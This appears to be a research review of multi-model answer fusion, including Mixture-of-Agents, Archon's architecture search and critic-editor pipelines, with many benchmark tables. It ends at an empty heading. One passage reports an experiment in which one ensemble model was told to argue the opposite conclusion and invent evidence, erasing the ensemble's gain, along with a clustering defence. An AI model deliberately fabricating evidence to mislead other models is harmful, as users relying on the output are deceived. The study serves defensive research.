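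The version with GPT-4o as the final fuser did much better on Arena-Hard, scoring 11 points above GPT-4o alone. A frontier model can evidently give better answers when it is shown drafts from weaker ones, but this version is not an open system. Readers can easily miss this distinction because the 2025 abstract lists Arena-Hard among the benchmarks on which MoA surpasses GPT-4o. The preprint that Wang and colleagues (2024) posted in June 2024 had no Arena-Hard results.

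On FLASK, which grades answers on 12 separate skills, the open system beat GPT-4o on correctness, factuality, insightfulness, completeness and metacognition, but its answers were wordier. MATH is a set of competition problems with known solutions, so a judge's taste matters very little. Qwen1.5-110B solved 50.0% of the problems alone and 57.0% after reading drafts from six models. WizardLM, the best of the six, solved 54.4%. Fusion therefore helped even where style could hardly affect the score, though it beat the best single model by only 2.6 percentage points.

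### Better than each model, or better than each answer?

These averages do not show whether a fused answer can be better than every answer that went into it, because an ensemble could outscore all its members just by picking well among their answers. If two models each win on a different half of the prompts, both average 50%, but oracle selection, which always picks the best available answer, would average 100%. Showing that fused answers are better than their inputs requires a comparison with oracle selection, which Wang and colleagues do not report.

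The paper includes one example in which the fused answer scored higher than every answer that went into it. For the question "How do you become an author?", the best of the six answers had a 0.16 chance of beating the baseline, and the fused answer had a 0.33 chance. All the answers are numbered lists of advice. The fused list has at least twelve steps, including "love for reading" and "marketing" from Llama, "choose your niche" and "self-publishing" from Qwen1.5-110B, and "finish your work" from WizardLM. It is better by the judge's standard, though that may only reflect its greater length, and it would still lose to the baseline about two times out of three.

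*Making, not Taking, the Best of N* (Khairi, D'souza and colleagues, 2025) compared fusing several translations with selecting one of them. Command A, an open model with 111 billion parameters, produced five translations of each text and then fused them. An automatic metric scored every version against a human reference. Fusion beat best-of-n in all ten languages. It also beat oracle selection in German, Russian and Chinese, by 0.8 points in Chinese. Oracle selection picks the candidate that scores highest on the same metric used for the final scores, so even narrow wins over it are good evidence that a fused answer can be better than all of its inputs. In the other seven languages, the best candidate scored higher than the fused translation.

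Fusion did not beat the best single candidate on long research answers in *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026). The study collected answers to 100 research questions from three private frontier models, and a fourth model, Grok 4.6, fused them in one call. A judge marked each answer against a detailed list of requirements. The fused answers averaged 69.1, compared with 70.5 for Claude Opus 5, the best single candidate, and 72.4 for oracle selection, which picks the highest-marked candidate for each question. The oracle's figure is somewhat inflated because the marks are imperfect, and picking the highest of three favors lucky ones. Grok scored only 50.2 when it answered alone, so reading the candidates' answers brought it almost to the level of the best candidate.

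The requirements also make it possible to trace what the fuser kept.

| Candidates that met a requirement | Number of requirements | Share met by the fused answer |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 1,585 | 97.4% |
| Two | 582 | 79.6% |
| One | 419 | 43.7% |
| None | 933 | 2.4% |

By these figures, the fused answers lost about 400 requirements that at least one candidate had met and added about 22 that none had. Most of the loss came from points that only one or two candidates made, the points that make fusion worthwhile. A two-step version, in which Grok analyzed the candidates in writing and then wrote an answer from that analysis, kept 51.1% of the points that only one candidate made. Its average of 71.0 was still below the oracle's.

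### Choosing, combining or solving again

A fuser that returns a good answer may have copied the best candidate, combined several, or solved the problem without using any of them. Farmanfarmaian (2026) points out in *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* that accuracy alone cannot show which of these happened. Wang and colleagues offer several pieces of evidence that each narrow the possibilities a little.

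Qwen1.5-110B was first used as a ranker, choosing one of the six answers instead of writing a new one. The fused answers scored much higher than the ones it chose, but it was probably a weak ranker. It was instructed to give only the name of the best model, so it could not write out a comparison before choosing, and Landesberg's experiments showed that a ranker's results depend heavily on the prompt. A more useful comparison is with the simplest selection rule, always returning WizardLM's answer. That rule scores 51.3% on AlpacaEval, while a single fusing step by Qwen1.5-110B scores 61.3%.

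Wang and colleagues also measured how many short runs of words the fused answer shared with each candidate. On a given prompt, it tended to share more with the candidates that the judge preferred, though the correlations were below 0.3 for every fuser. Fusers may draw more on the better candidates, but good answers to the same question also contain the same facts, so a fuser that wrote a good answer from scratch would show the same pattern. Averaged over all prompts, Qwen1.5-110B's fused answers overlapped most with its own drafts, ahead of WizardLM's, even though WizardLM's drafts won more often. This could be a bias toward its own answers, or the model may just phrase things similarly each time.

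Rewriting alone explains only about four of the 17 points that fusion added to Qwen1.5-110B's AlpacaEval score. The score rose from 43.9% to 47.8% when the model rewrote a single draft of its own, and to 61.3% when it worked from six drafts by six models.

Farmanfarmaian's experiment has the cleanest control. He gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, competition maths problems with four candidate solutions each, and also had it solve the same problems without them. He knew the right answers, so he could group the sets of candidates by how many were correct. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

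| Correct candidates out of four | Fusing | Fresh attempt | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5 | 27.7 | 0.0 |
| One | 67.2 | 43.0 | 15.6 |
| Two or more | 88.7 | 59.7 | 96.0 |

When every candidate was wrong, the fuser still solved 15.5% of the problems, but the model would have solved 27.7% without reading any candidates. Any claim that fusion can correct a set of entirely wrong candidates needs this control. *Compute as Teacher* (2025) makes such a claim but tests it by giving the fuser one candidate instead of eight. The fuser gained almost nothing with one candidate (0.80 against 0.79) but beat majority voting with eight (0.85 against 0.81). The extra candidates therefore helped overall, but this test does not show that they helped when all of them were wrong.

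When at least two candidates were correct, fusion did far better than a fresh attempt, but taking the most common answer did at least as well as fusion. Fusion looks most useful when exactly one candidate is right, because a vote then usually fails, while the fuser found the answer two times out of three. Its lead over a fresh attempt in that case could be due to chance, and all the results come from one small model on 60 problems.

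Wrong candidates may do harm partly by leading the model to do less reasoning of its own. The model wrote about 1,700 tokens when given four wrong solutions, compared with 8,300 when it solved the problem from scratch. Solutions to unrelated problems also lowered its accuracy, by 16 points, so the harm doesn't come only from the model adopting the candidates' errors.

A fuser can combine answers when a task requires it. Farmanfarmaian built problems whose answer was the sum of two numbers, each given in a different wrong candidate. The fuser solved 77% of them, and a fresh attempt solved none. It is less clear whether this happens often on ordinary prompts. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) cites earlier work in which fused solutions often turned out to be copies of one candidate, and it trains small models to select instead, with equal success. Those are reasoning tasks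 with one right answer. Chat prompts probably leave more room for combining, because it is much easier to add an item to a list of advice than to add half of one proof to another.

### Good proposers and good fusers

Wang and colleagues tested each model in both roles to find out which matters more. The third column below shows the results when the model fuses one answer from each of the six models. The fourth shows the results when the model writes all six candidates and Qwen1.5-110B fuses them. All figures are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval, using two-layer setups.

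| Model | Alone | As fuser | As proposer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-110B | 43.9 | 61.3 | 56.7 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 36.6 | 59.3 | 53.3 |
| WizardLM-2 8x22B | 51.3 | 52.9 | 63.8 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 30.9 | 48.4 | 54.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 34.4 | 45.0 | 60.6 |
| DBRX | – | 41.5 | 55.1 |

A straight-line fit for each role, predicting the ensemble's score from the score the model gets on its own, had a slope of 0.588 for fusers and 0.281 for proposers. A fuser that scores 10 points higher on its own therefore goes with an ensemble that scores about 5.9 points higher, compared with 2.8 points for the same improvement in the proposer. In the raw scores, changing the fuser moves the ensemble's score across a range of 20 points, while changing the source of all six candidates moves it across 10.

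Each line is based on only six models, however, and some of them lie far from it. WizardLM is the best model alone and the best proposer (six samples from it even beat the full mixture of models), but as a fuser it gains only 1.6 points from reading six answers. The line predicts 60.0% for it, seven points more than it got. Qwen1.5-72B is much weaker alone but beats its prediction by eight points. A model that answers well evidently doesn't always fuse well. *A Scalable Multi-LLM Collaboration System with Retrieval-based Selection and Exploration-Exploitation-Driven Enhancement* (2025) later found the same in a test of six fusers. Qwen3-32B beat Llama 3.3 70B by 8 points on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge and reasoning test, but was 4 points worse as a fuser. Scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions exactly, predicted fusing skill better, which makes sense because fusing requires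 following a long instruction.

Khairi and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion about which role matters. In their tests, the fuser had to be large. A 4-billion-parameter model worked better as a ranker, and going from 27 to 111 billion parameters raised the fused answers' win rate by 5.5 points. But two large fusers, Command A and DeepSeek-V3, differed by only 1.5 points (65.4% against 63.9%), while drawing all candidates from DeepSeek-V3 instead of five different models lowered the win rate by over six points. On a set of geography questions, Command A alone was right 40.5% of the time, the lowest of the five models. When it fused all five models' answers, it was right 58.6% of the time, almost 10 points above the best single model.

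The two results are compatible if a model's skill at fusing matters much less above some threshold. Several of the 2024 models were poor at fusing, so the choice of fuser made a large difference. Both of Khairi and colleagues' large fusers were probably good enough that the candidates limited the quality of the fused answer.

### Fusing compared with debating

Instead of fusing their answers, models can debate them over several rounds before settling on one. Wang and colleagues compared MoA with two debate methods on AlpacaEval. In MAD, debaters take opposing sides and a judge decides. In ReConcile, models hold a round-table discussion and then vote, with each vote weighted by the model's confidence.

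| Method | One round | Two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| MoA | 61.3 | 65.7 |
| MAD | 53.5 | 50.6 |
| ReConcile | 47.6 | 47.7 |

Qwen1.5-110B alone scored 43.9%, so all three methods helped. They cost nearly the same when run for the same number of rounds. Only MoA improved much with a second round, and MAD got worse.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the debate methods. Both were designed for questions with short, definite answers, and the researchers had to rewrite their prompts for chat. They also removed ReConcile's confidence levels, which its weighted vote depends on. The table supports only the narrower claim that asking a model to merge several answers works better than asking models to argue about them when prompts are open-ended and there is often no single position to defend.

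### What misleads a fuser

Some failures are cosmetic. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a model that uses fusion, notes that fused answers contain phrases like "combining the best of both responses" unless the instructions forbid them. It also notes that the fuser copies the candidates' formatting even when the user asked for something else. Khairi and colleagues found a slight bias toward whichever candidates came first.

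Adding material can also add errors. *Cost-Pragmatic Quality Gating and Selection-Fusion Multi-Model Combiners for BioASQ* (2026) merged the lists that several frontier models gave in answer to biomedical questions, such as which genes are linked to a disease. The merged lists contained more of the right items than any single model's list, but GPT-5.5 alone scored higher on F1, which also penalises wrong items.

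This trade-off is worse on questions where one wrong fact makes the whole answer wrong. Tang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Gemini-3-Pro*, reran MoA with open models from 2025, using the three strongest for each benchmark. On Arena-Hard, the fused answers beat the best open model by 80.0 to 77.8. On SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts, they were right 43.0% of the time, compared with 54.0% for the best single model. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, they scored 78.3 to the best model's 88.3, though on only about 60 questions. If one model gives the right date for an obscure event and two others confidently give wrong ones, the fuser has to choose between them, and the wording of the answers may not show which is right. The comparison slightly favours the single model, because Tang and colleagues picked it after seeing the test scores.

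A deliberately misleading candidate does much more damage. In *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025) built a seven-model MoA with Llama 3.1 70B as the final fuser. It scored 49.2% on AlpacaEval, against 38.1% for Llama alone. They then told one model in the second layer, Llama 3.1 405B, to argue for the opposite conclusion and to invent evidence if that helped. The score fell to 37.9%, erasing the gain. A smaller deceptive model did less harm. Using a larger fuser didn't reduce the harm on AlpacaEval, but it did on a multiple-choice reading test, where one deceptive model lowered accuracy to 72% with an 8-billion-parameter fuser and to 92% with a 405-billion-parameter one.

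A weak candidate does far less harm than a sabotaged one. When Khairi and colleagues replaced one of their five models, Gemma 3 27B, with the 4-billion-parameter version, the fused answers' win rate fell by only 0.4 points. For builders who choose their own models, confident mistakes are a bigger concern than sabotage, which becomes a realistic risk when outsiders supply some of the models.

Wolf and colleagues found a defence that needs little computation. They convert each candidate into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, sort the candidates into two clusters, and discard the smaller cluster before fusing. This restored the AlpacaEval score to 50.2%. But the filter removes unusual answers, so it can also discard a correct answer that only one model gave.

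Fusers already tend to side with the majority without such a filter. In an experiment on news claims in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a summarising model was told to weigh the evidence and decide, with no mention of majorities, but it still endorsed false claims that most of its sources supported. The problem seems to grow with group size. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) studied models that discuss a question before answering. Groups of three overrode a correct minority and ended up wrong in 11.4% of cases, and groups of seven in 17.7%. Part of that increase occurs because a larger group more often contains a model that is right. But the share of cases in which a correct minority prevailed also fell, from 7.9% to 2.5%.

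Training the fuser may help more than filtering its input. *The Majority is not always right* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to recover correct answers that only a minority of candidates give, rewarding it for correct final answers. *CoT-based Synthesizer*, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, trains a model to reason through the candidates step by step and produce a correct answer even when all of them are flawed. Both methods are for reasoning tasks, where a program can check the result. For open-ended chat, the training signal would have to come from a reward model or a judge, with the same kinds of errors that rankers make.

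## What do critics, verifiers and automated search add?

An ensemble can rank its candidates, fuse the best ones and repeat, with a critic or a checking step anywhere in between. Nobody knows in advance which order works best. Saad-Falcon, Lafuente and colleagues (2024), in *An Architecture Search Framework for Inference-Time Techniques*, built Archon, a program that tries many arrangements on part of a benchmark and keeps the best one.

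### The parts and the rules for ordering them

Archon's building blocks include the proposers, rankers, critics and fusers described earlier, as well as two kinds of checking step. The fuser receives each candidate with the critic's comments on it.

A verifier makes two calls per candidate answer. In the first, the model explains why the answer is correct. In the second, it reads the answer and the explanation and gives a verdict. Only answers with a favourable verdict go further. Arguing for an answer before judging it probably makes the model too lenient.

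The other check uses unit tests, which in Archon are statements about the answer rather than code. A model reads the answer and decides whether each statement is true. For MT-Bench's blog post about Hawaii, one test was that the post mentions at least two cultural experiences specific to Hawaii. For a puzzle about which of two dice players is more likely to win, the tests required an explanation of the probabilities and a conclusion, but none specified who should win, so a wrong answer could pass them all.

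The parts go in layers. Each layer receives the prompt and the candidates from the layer before, and a few rules limit the order:

- Proposers go in the first layer and nowhere else.
- A layer holds only one kind of part. Several fusers can share a layer, but a critic, ranker or verifier works alone.
- A critic must come before a ranker or a fuser, because otherwise nothing would use its comments.
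- The model that writes the unit tests comes directly before the one that applies them.

### Searching 9,576 arrangements

The search covers designs with one to ten proposers, one to five samples from each, and 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 fusers in each of three middle layers. Each design can have a verifier, unit tests or neither before the last fuser. That makes 10 × 5 × 5³ × 3 = 18,750 combinations, or 9,576 after removing invalid ones, such as those with more first-round answers than a fuser can read.

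Testing all of them would be expensive, so Archon uses Bayesian optimisation. It first tests about 230 random arrangements. A statistical model called a Gaussian process then predicts a score for every untested arrangement x, along with how uncertain that prediction is. Archon next tests the arrangement with the highest expected improvement:

EI(x) = E[ max(0, f(x) − f(x⁺)) ]

Here f is the benchmark score minus a penalty for the computation used, and x⁺ is the best arrangement so far. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best score is 60. Arrangement A has a predicted score of 61 with a standard deviation of 1, and arrangement B has 58 with a standard deviation of 6. If the predictions are normally distributed, A's expected improvement is 1.08 and B's is 1.53. Archon tests B, because B might be much better and a bad result uses up only one trial. It then updates the predictions and repeats.

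On MT-Bench, with a limit of 50 model calls per reply, this search settled after 589 trials, while changing one setting at a time took 4,895 and random testing took 5,843. With a limit of 10 calls, the advantage was small, as the three methods took 254, 343 and 387 trials.

The search uses a random 20% of each benchmark, and the main results come from the other 80%. For MT-Bench, 20% is only 16 questions, so the search may have picked the winning arrangement partly by luck. That luck doesn't carry over to the held-out questions, so it shouldn't inflate the reported score.

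One of the systems the search found, for general use with both open and private models, works like this:

1. Ten models answer the prompt once each.
2. A critic comments on the ten answers, and a ranker keeps the best.
3. Eight fusers each write a new answer from what is left.
4. The critic and ranker go over these eight answers, and six fusers write new ones. The same happens again with four fusers.
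5. After a last round of criticism and ranking, one fuser writes the reply.

The critic is an open model, Qwen2 72B, but Anthropic's proprietary Claude 3.5 Sonnet fuses the answers. Searches that targeted a single task produced different designs for different tasks. The maths system starts with many answers and quickly narrows them to one, while the coding system criticises and rewrites a single answer several times.

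### What each part contributed

The component tests on Arena-Hard used eight large open models. The baseline answers came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a score of 50% means performing as well as that model.

| Setup | Win rate on Arena-Hard |
|---|---|
| Best single open model, one answer | 45.6 |
| Eight models + unit tests | 46.1 |
| Eight models + ranker | 50.5 |
| Eight models + verifier | 52.4 |
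| Eight models + fuser | 54.3 |
| Eight models + unit tests + fuser | 56.4 |
| Eight models + ranker + fuser | 57.2 |
| Eight models + critic + fuser | 58.8 |
| Eight models + verifier + fuser | 59.2 |
| Eight models + critic + verifier + fuser | 59.5 |
| Eight models + critic + ranker + fuser | 60.9 |

The fuser gives the largest gain, 8.7 points over the best single model. A critic adds 4.5 points to that and a verifier 4.9, but their gains overlap a lot, since using both is only 0.3 points better than using the verifier without the critic. Standard errors run from 0.3 to 0.8 points, so the order of the last few rows is uncertain.

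The averages that Saad-Falcon and colleagues give across benchmarks are harder to use, because the main text and the appendix disagree.

| Part | Main text | Appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Critic, added to ten models and a fuser | 11.5 points | 3.1 points |
| Fuser | 8.9% | 5.2 points over the best single model |
| Ranker, compared with a random choice | 10.8% | 3.8% |

The two fuser figures may be the same result in different units, since 5.2 points is 8.9% of a score of 58. The critic's figures are both in percentage points, so they can't both be right. The lower one is much more believable, because the critic added 4.5 points on Arena-Hard. When the researchers repeated the test with ten samples from GPT-4o, it added between 0 and 4.2 points on each of seven benchmarks.

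In both versions, the ranker came within 2.7% of oracle selection on MT-Bench and Arena-Hard. If these percentages are read as percentage points, the ranker recovered about 60% of the gain from perfect selection using the appendix's figure, or 80% using the main text's. Landesberg measured only 21% for GPT-5. Archon's ranker was a weaker model, Qwen2 72B, prompted to rank all the candidates without giving reasons. It may have done well because the judge's preferences depended partly on style, which is easy to see. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also found that rankers help most on prompts where style matters.

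These tests compare fusion with oracle selection, which the MoA paper did not do. Fusing the ranker's top five answers scored 3.6 points higher on average than oracle selection. Fused answers therefore sometimes beat all their inputs on chat prompts, at least by the judge's standard. Part of that gain may come from longer answers, because neither MT-Bench nor Arena-Hard corrected for length.

Verifiers helped mainly on reasoning. Adding a verifier to an ensemble that already had a critic and a fuser raised scores by 3.2 points on the two MixEvals and by 1.2 points on the three chat benchmarks. Unit tests added 1.5 points across both groups and were more useful for programming problems.

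Checking and ranking answers without fusing them could lower accuracy. GPT-4o solved 82.1% of the competition problems in MATH with one answer each. Drawing ten answers and filtering them with a verifier lowered this to 75.5%, and using a ranker lowered it to 77.3%. Picking one of the ten at random should have left the score about the same, so both steps apparently favoured wrong answers. Using a critic, a ranker and a fuser together raised the score to 87.0%.

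Adding more layers of fusers soon stopped raising scores, but scores kept rising with critics and rankers between the layers. These results are for models with about 70 billion parameters or more. Models with 7 billion parameters were decent rankers but poor critics and fusers.

### The open systems against single models

Archon produced two kinds of system from open models alone: a general-purpose one tuned on all the benchmarks together, and task-specific ones each tuned on a single benchmark. Their 2024 scores on the complete benchmarks were as follows.

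| System | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | MixEval | MixEval-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archon, open, task-specific | 71.6 | 66.7 | 89.5 | 89.6 | 67.5 |
| Archon, open, general-purpose | 67.5 | 63.0 | 85.1 | 86.9 | 65.5 |
| MoA, open | 51.6 | 65.1 | 84.2 | 87.3 | 62.5 |
| GPT-4o | 44.7 | 57.5 | 80.3 | 88.0 | 63.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | baseline | 52.4 | 80.9 | 89.7 | 68.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 44.7 | 40.3 | 64.1 | 88.9 | 66.2 |

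The MT-Bench scores here are win rates against Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of the usual grades. The AlpacaEval scores are length-controlled, and MoA's AlpacaEval score comes from the MoA paper. Arena-Hard uses its standard baseline, GPT-4-0314.

The task-specific systems beat GPT-4o on all five benchmarks. They beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the three that use a judge but trailed it slightly on both MixEvals. The general-purpose system is the fairer comparison with a single model, since nobody retunes GPT-4o for each benchmark, but its results are more mixed. It lost to GPT-4o on MixEval, to MoA on AlpacaEval, and to Llama 3.1 405B, a single open model, on both MixEvals.

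On the held-out part of Arena-Hard, Archon's general-purpose system scored 85.6 and its task-specific one 89.6. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81.4, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 81.7 and MoA 85.3. The near-tie with MoA may be misleading. MoA's own paper reported only 77.4 on Arena-Hard, and 71.3 for the cheaper MoA-Lite. Saad-Falcon and colleagues give MoA-Lite 87.8 on the full set, above both MoA and their own general-purpose system. But when Claude 3.5 Sonnet supplied the baseline answers, MoA-Lite won 40.6% of the time, MoA 52.2% and the general-purpose system 66.2%. That order makes more sense, and it suggests that Archon's lead over MoA is larger than 0.3 points.

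### Why MixEval gained so little

Saad-Falcon and colleagues suggest that reasoning tasks need designs tailored more closely to each task. They ran a separate search for each of six datasets within MixEval, and the resulting designs beat their general-purpose system by only 1.5 points on MixEval and 3.0 on MixEval-Hard. The gains they report, 3.7 and 8.9 points, are over Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the general-purpose system already beat by 2.2 and 5.9 points on the same six datasets.

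The six datasets also leave out MMLU, which makes up about a fifth of MixEval, and the average gives each dataset equal weight. On the complete MixEval, even the general-purpose system that could use private models scored 88.1, below Claude's 89.7.

The gain on MixEval is small partly because the best single models already score almost 90%. That can't explain the small gain on MixEval-Hard, where almost a third of the marks were still available. The kind of question probably matters more. Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested individual models as fusers, each reading one answer from each of ten models. For the five large open models with results on all three benchmarks, fusing raised the AlpacaEval score by an average of 12.1 points over the model's own answers. The average change was a 1.4-point drop on MixEval and a 1.7-point rise on MixEval-Hard. A fuser can nearly always add detail to a chat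 answer, but added detail doesn't raise the score on a question with one short answer.

### Where the average of 15.1% comes from

In their abstract, Saad-Falcon and colleagues put Archon's average lead over the strongest single models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and o1, at 15.1%. According to the results section, that figure is for Archon systems built from private models, while open Archon systems lead the best open approaches by 11.2%. Even the best task-specific systems lead o1 by only 8.1%. These averages also cover maths and programming problems.

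In the table above, the task-specific open systems lead GPT-4o by an average of 10.2 points over five benchmarks. More than half of that lead comes from MT-Bench, the smallest of the five. Without MT-Bench, the average lead falls to 6.0 points, and the general-purpose system's lead falls from 6.8 to 2.8 points.

The lay summary of *An Architecture Search Framework for Inference-Time Techniques* says that Archon won "while using fewer compute resources". This comparison can only be with some other multi-call systems, because Archon makes 30 to 45 calls per reply, compared with one for GPT-4o.

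There is little sign that overfitting to the tuning prompts inflated Archon's lead. On Arena-Hard, its task-specific open system led Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 8.2 points on the held-out prompts and by 8.6 on the full set, which includes the tuning prompts.

Holding out prompts doesn't remove every advantage, because the held-out prompts come from the same source as the tuning prompts, and the same judge scores them against the same baseline answers. If the judge gives higher scores to long answers with many headings, the search will select arrangements that produce them, and those arrangements will also score well on the held-out prompts. The ordering rules and the limits of the search also came from earlier component tests, which apparently used the same seven benchmarks in full.

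Saad-Falcon and colleagues reply with a transfer test. They ran a general-purpose system, without retuning, on GPQA, MMLU and MMLU-Pro, and compared it with Archon systems tuned for each test. On 500 MMLU questions it scored 76.5%, which is 94% of the tuned system's 81.5%. On each of the three tests it reached at least 91% of the tuned score. ADAS and AFlow, two earlier programs that automatically design chains of model calls, kept only about three quarters of their tuned scores on MMLU.

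This is good evidence that Archon's designs are less specialised than those of its rivals. It doesn't address the concern about the judge, since all three tests have answer keys. The comparison also leaves out single models, so we can't tell whether the ensemble beat its own best member on the new tests. The system used private models as well as open ones.

### A critic trained on human feedback

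Archon's critics are ordinary chat models working from an instruction. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3*, trained a dedicated critic at the chip maker NVIDIA, along with a second model that edits answers according to the criticism. (This is a different Wang from the MoA paper's.)

More than 7,000 people contributed to the training data. Three to five of them reviewed each answer in two to ten sentences, starting with how helpful it was, and the researchers kept the three reviews that agreed most. Other annotators then rewrote answers to fix the problems raised in the reviews. The researchers trained one copy of Llama 3.3 70B to write the reviews and another to make the edits.

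The editing model at first returned about 30% of answers unchanged, even when the feedback identified clear faults. Human editors keep most of an answer's wording, so the model easily learned to copy. The researchers trained a reward model to score good edits above both unchanged answers and edits that ignored the feedback. They then used it to train the editing model with reinforcement learning, which stopped the copying.

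In the basic setup, a model answers the prompt and the critic writes ten reviews. The system drops any review that calls the answer perfect, picks up to three of the rest at random, and passes them to the editor. The setup raised the Arena-Hard score of Llama 3.3 70B from 62.4 to 74.8. For Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B, a stronger open model that NVIDIA built on Llama 3.1, the score rose only from 85.0 to 87.0, with a margin of error of about 1.5 points on each figure.

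The researchers then replaced or removed parts to see which ones mattered, using the Nemotron model.

| Setup | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | Average length on MT-Bench (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron alone | 57.6 | 85.0 | 2,200 |
| Trained critic and trained editor | 62.8 | 87.0 | 2,614 |
| The same, without reinforcement learning | 64.4 | 86.4 | 2,284 |
| Trained critic, Nemotron edits | 66.2 | 85.4 | 2,321 |
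| Nemotron criticises and edits | 64.6 | 84.6 | 3,587 |
| Trained editor, no criticism | 67.4 | 84.5 | 2,534 |

Editing without criticism gave the best result on AlpacaEval but the worst on Arena-Hard. Wang and colleagues attribute this to difficulty, arguing that easy questions need only general polish, while hard ones need someone to point out the actual mistake. That is plausible, but the evidence is weak. In the fairest comparison, between the two editors trained without reinforcement learning, criticism added 1.9 points, which is close to the margin of error.

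The evidence for a trained critic is stronger when more compute is used. Sampling 16 answers from Nemotron and choosing the best with a reward model scored 88.5 on Arena-Hard. Sampling eight answers, editing each one with about 16 useful reviews, and then selecting one scored 91.0 with roughly the same number of tokens. Many reviews only described the answer, so the researchers identified useful ones by counting words such as "however", "lack" and "improve".

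A newer ranker raised the score again, to 92.7, compared with 90.4 for OpenAI's o1-preview and 92.3 for DeepSeek R1, a single open model. The lead over R1 is within the margin of error. The researchers also chose which steps to expand using Arena-Hard scores and, unlike Saad-Falcon and colleagues, held out no prompts. They don't report best-of-16 with the newer ranker, so it is unclear how much of the 2.5-point advantage over plain selection would remain.

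Wang and colleagues also had people compare the expanded system with Nemotron alone on 50 general prompts. Of the 44 usable comparisons, the system's answer was better in 16, about the same in 21 and worse in 7. If the two were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 7 would happen by chance about 9% of the time. The reviewers mostly credited better facts, coherence and concision, which is encouraging because length alone wouldn't explain those judgments.

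A single model can keep much of the benefit if it is trained on the system's answers. After training on about 22,000 of them, Llama 3.3 70B scored 88.8 on Arena-Hard with one call, up from 62.4. Most of that gain probably comes from imitating Nemotron, which wrote the first drafts and scores 85.0 by itself. The 3.4 points Nemotron gained from the same training are the better estimate of what the criticism, editing and selection added.

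## Is it better to mix models or to sample the best one repeatedly?

An ensemble of six candidate answers can include one from each of six models or six from the strongest model. Researchers have found evidence for both choices.

Wang and colleagues, who introduced MoA, favoured mixing models. They compared candidates from different models with repeated samples from one model, using length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval. Both tests used a two-layer system with Qwen1.5-110B as the fuser.

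| Candidates | From different models | From one model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58.8 | 54.5 |
| 3 | 58.0 | 56.1 |
| 6 | 61.3 | 56.7 |

Saad-Falcon and colleagues reached the same conclusion with Archon. They credit extra models with a gain of 18.5% and extra samples with 9.3%, but those percentages come from separate charts. In a more useful direct comparison on MT-Bench and Arena-Hard, ranking and fusing answers from several open models worked better than doing the same with repeated samples from the best one, WizardLM-2 8x22B.

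Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*. (This is not the Li behind Arena-Hard.) They kept Wang and colleagues' benchmark, fuser and pool of six models, but drew all six candidates from WizardLM. This system, Self-MoA, scored 65.7%, against 59.1% for the mixture. The paper appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026.

### Which model supplied the samples

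Wang and colleagues don't name the model behind their single-model column. Li and colleagues suspected that it was a weak one, and the original paper's data support them. When Wang and colleagues tested each model as the only proposer, as described earlier, only Qwen1.5-110B scored 56.7%, the same as the figure for six samples in the table above, so it was almost certainly the unnamed model. WizardLM scored 63.8% in the same test, 2.5 points more than the mixture.

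The two papers therefore give the same ranking. Six samples from WizardLM beat the mixture, and the mixture beats six samples from any of the other five models. Single-proposer systems average 57.4% across all six models, about four points less than the mixture, so someone who had to pick a model without knowing which was best would do better to mix.

WizardLM's lead is 2.5 points in one paper and 6.6 in the other, by Li and colleagues, who got a score about two points higher for the WizardLM samples and about two points lower for the mixture. The true lead is probably somewhere in between. Li and colleagues list the three-layer mixture at 65.4%, practically level with Self-MoA, but it needs 13 model calls instead of seven.

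The two approaches are hard to distinguish on MT-Bench. With two layers, Self-MoA scored 9.13 and the mixture scored 9.06. That difference is smaller than the variation Wang and colleagues saw between runs of their own system. The three-layer mixture scored 9.25. With GPT-4o as the fuser, Self-MoA scored 9.52, the two-layer mixture 9.39, and the three-layer mixture 9.40.

Sampling WizardLM repeatedly also beats mixing models when the aggregator picks one of the candidates instead of fusing them into a new answer. Li and colleagues had Qwen1.5-110B choose the candidate most consistent with the others. It scored 60.2% with WizardLM's samples and 53.8% with the six models' answers. The average model in the pool scores 37% on its own, 16 points below WizardLM, so most of the mixture's candidates were much worse than WizardLM's.

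### The best model for which job?

Self-MoA's main result relied on two models. WizardLM generated the candidate answers, and Qwen1.5-110B combined them into one. WizardLM is poor at combining answers, so using it for both steps would probably have lowered the score.

A model's own score also doesn't reliably predict how useful it is as a proposer. On its own, Llama 3 70B scores almost 10 points lower than Qwen1.5-110B, yet Qwen1.5-110B scored about four points higher when it fused six of Llama's samples than six of its own. Drafts may help a fuser more when they differ from what it would have written, even if a weaker model wrote them.

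Sampling the best model repeatedly also requires knowing which model is best. This was easy on AlpacaEval, where WizardLM led by more than seven points. On MT-Bench, the top model from the same pool differs between the two papers. Wang and colleagues measured 8.96 for Qwen1.5-110B and 8.78 for WizardLM, while Li and colleagues measured 8.61 and 8.99. Someone relying on Wang and colleagues' scores would have sampled Qwen1.5-110B, which turned out to be a worse proposer than the mixture.

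Li and colleagues also tried Self-MoA on the two models then at the top of the AlpacaEval leaderboard, both tuned versions of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Each model fused four of its own samples, and the scores rose from 76.7% to 78.5% and from 72.4% to 75.0%. Repeated sampling therefore still helped very high-scoring models, but the test included no mixture for comparison.

### Three specialists

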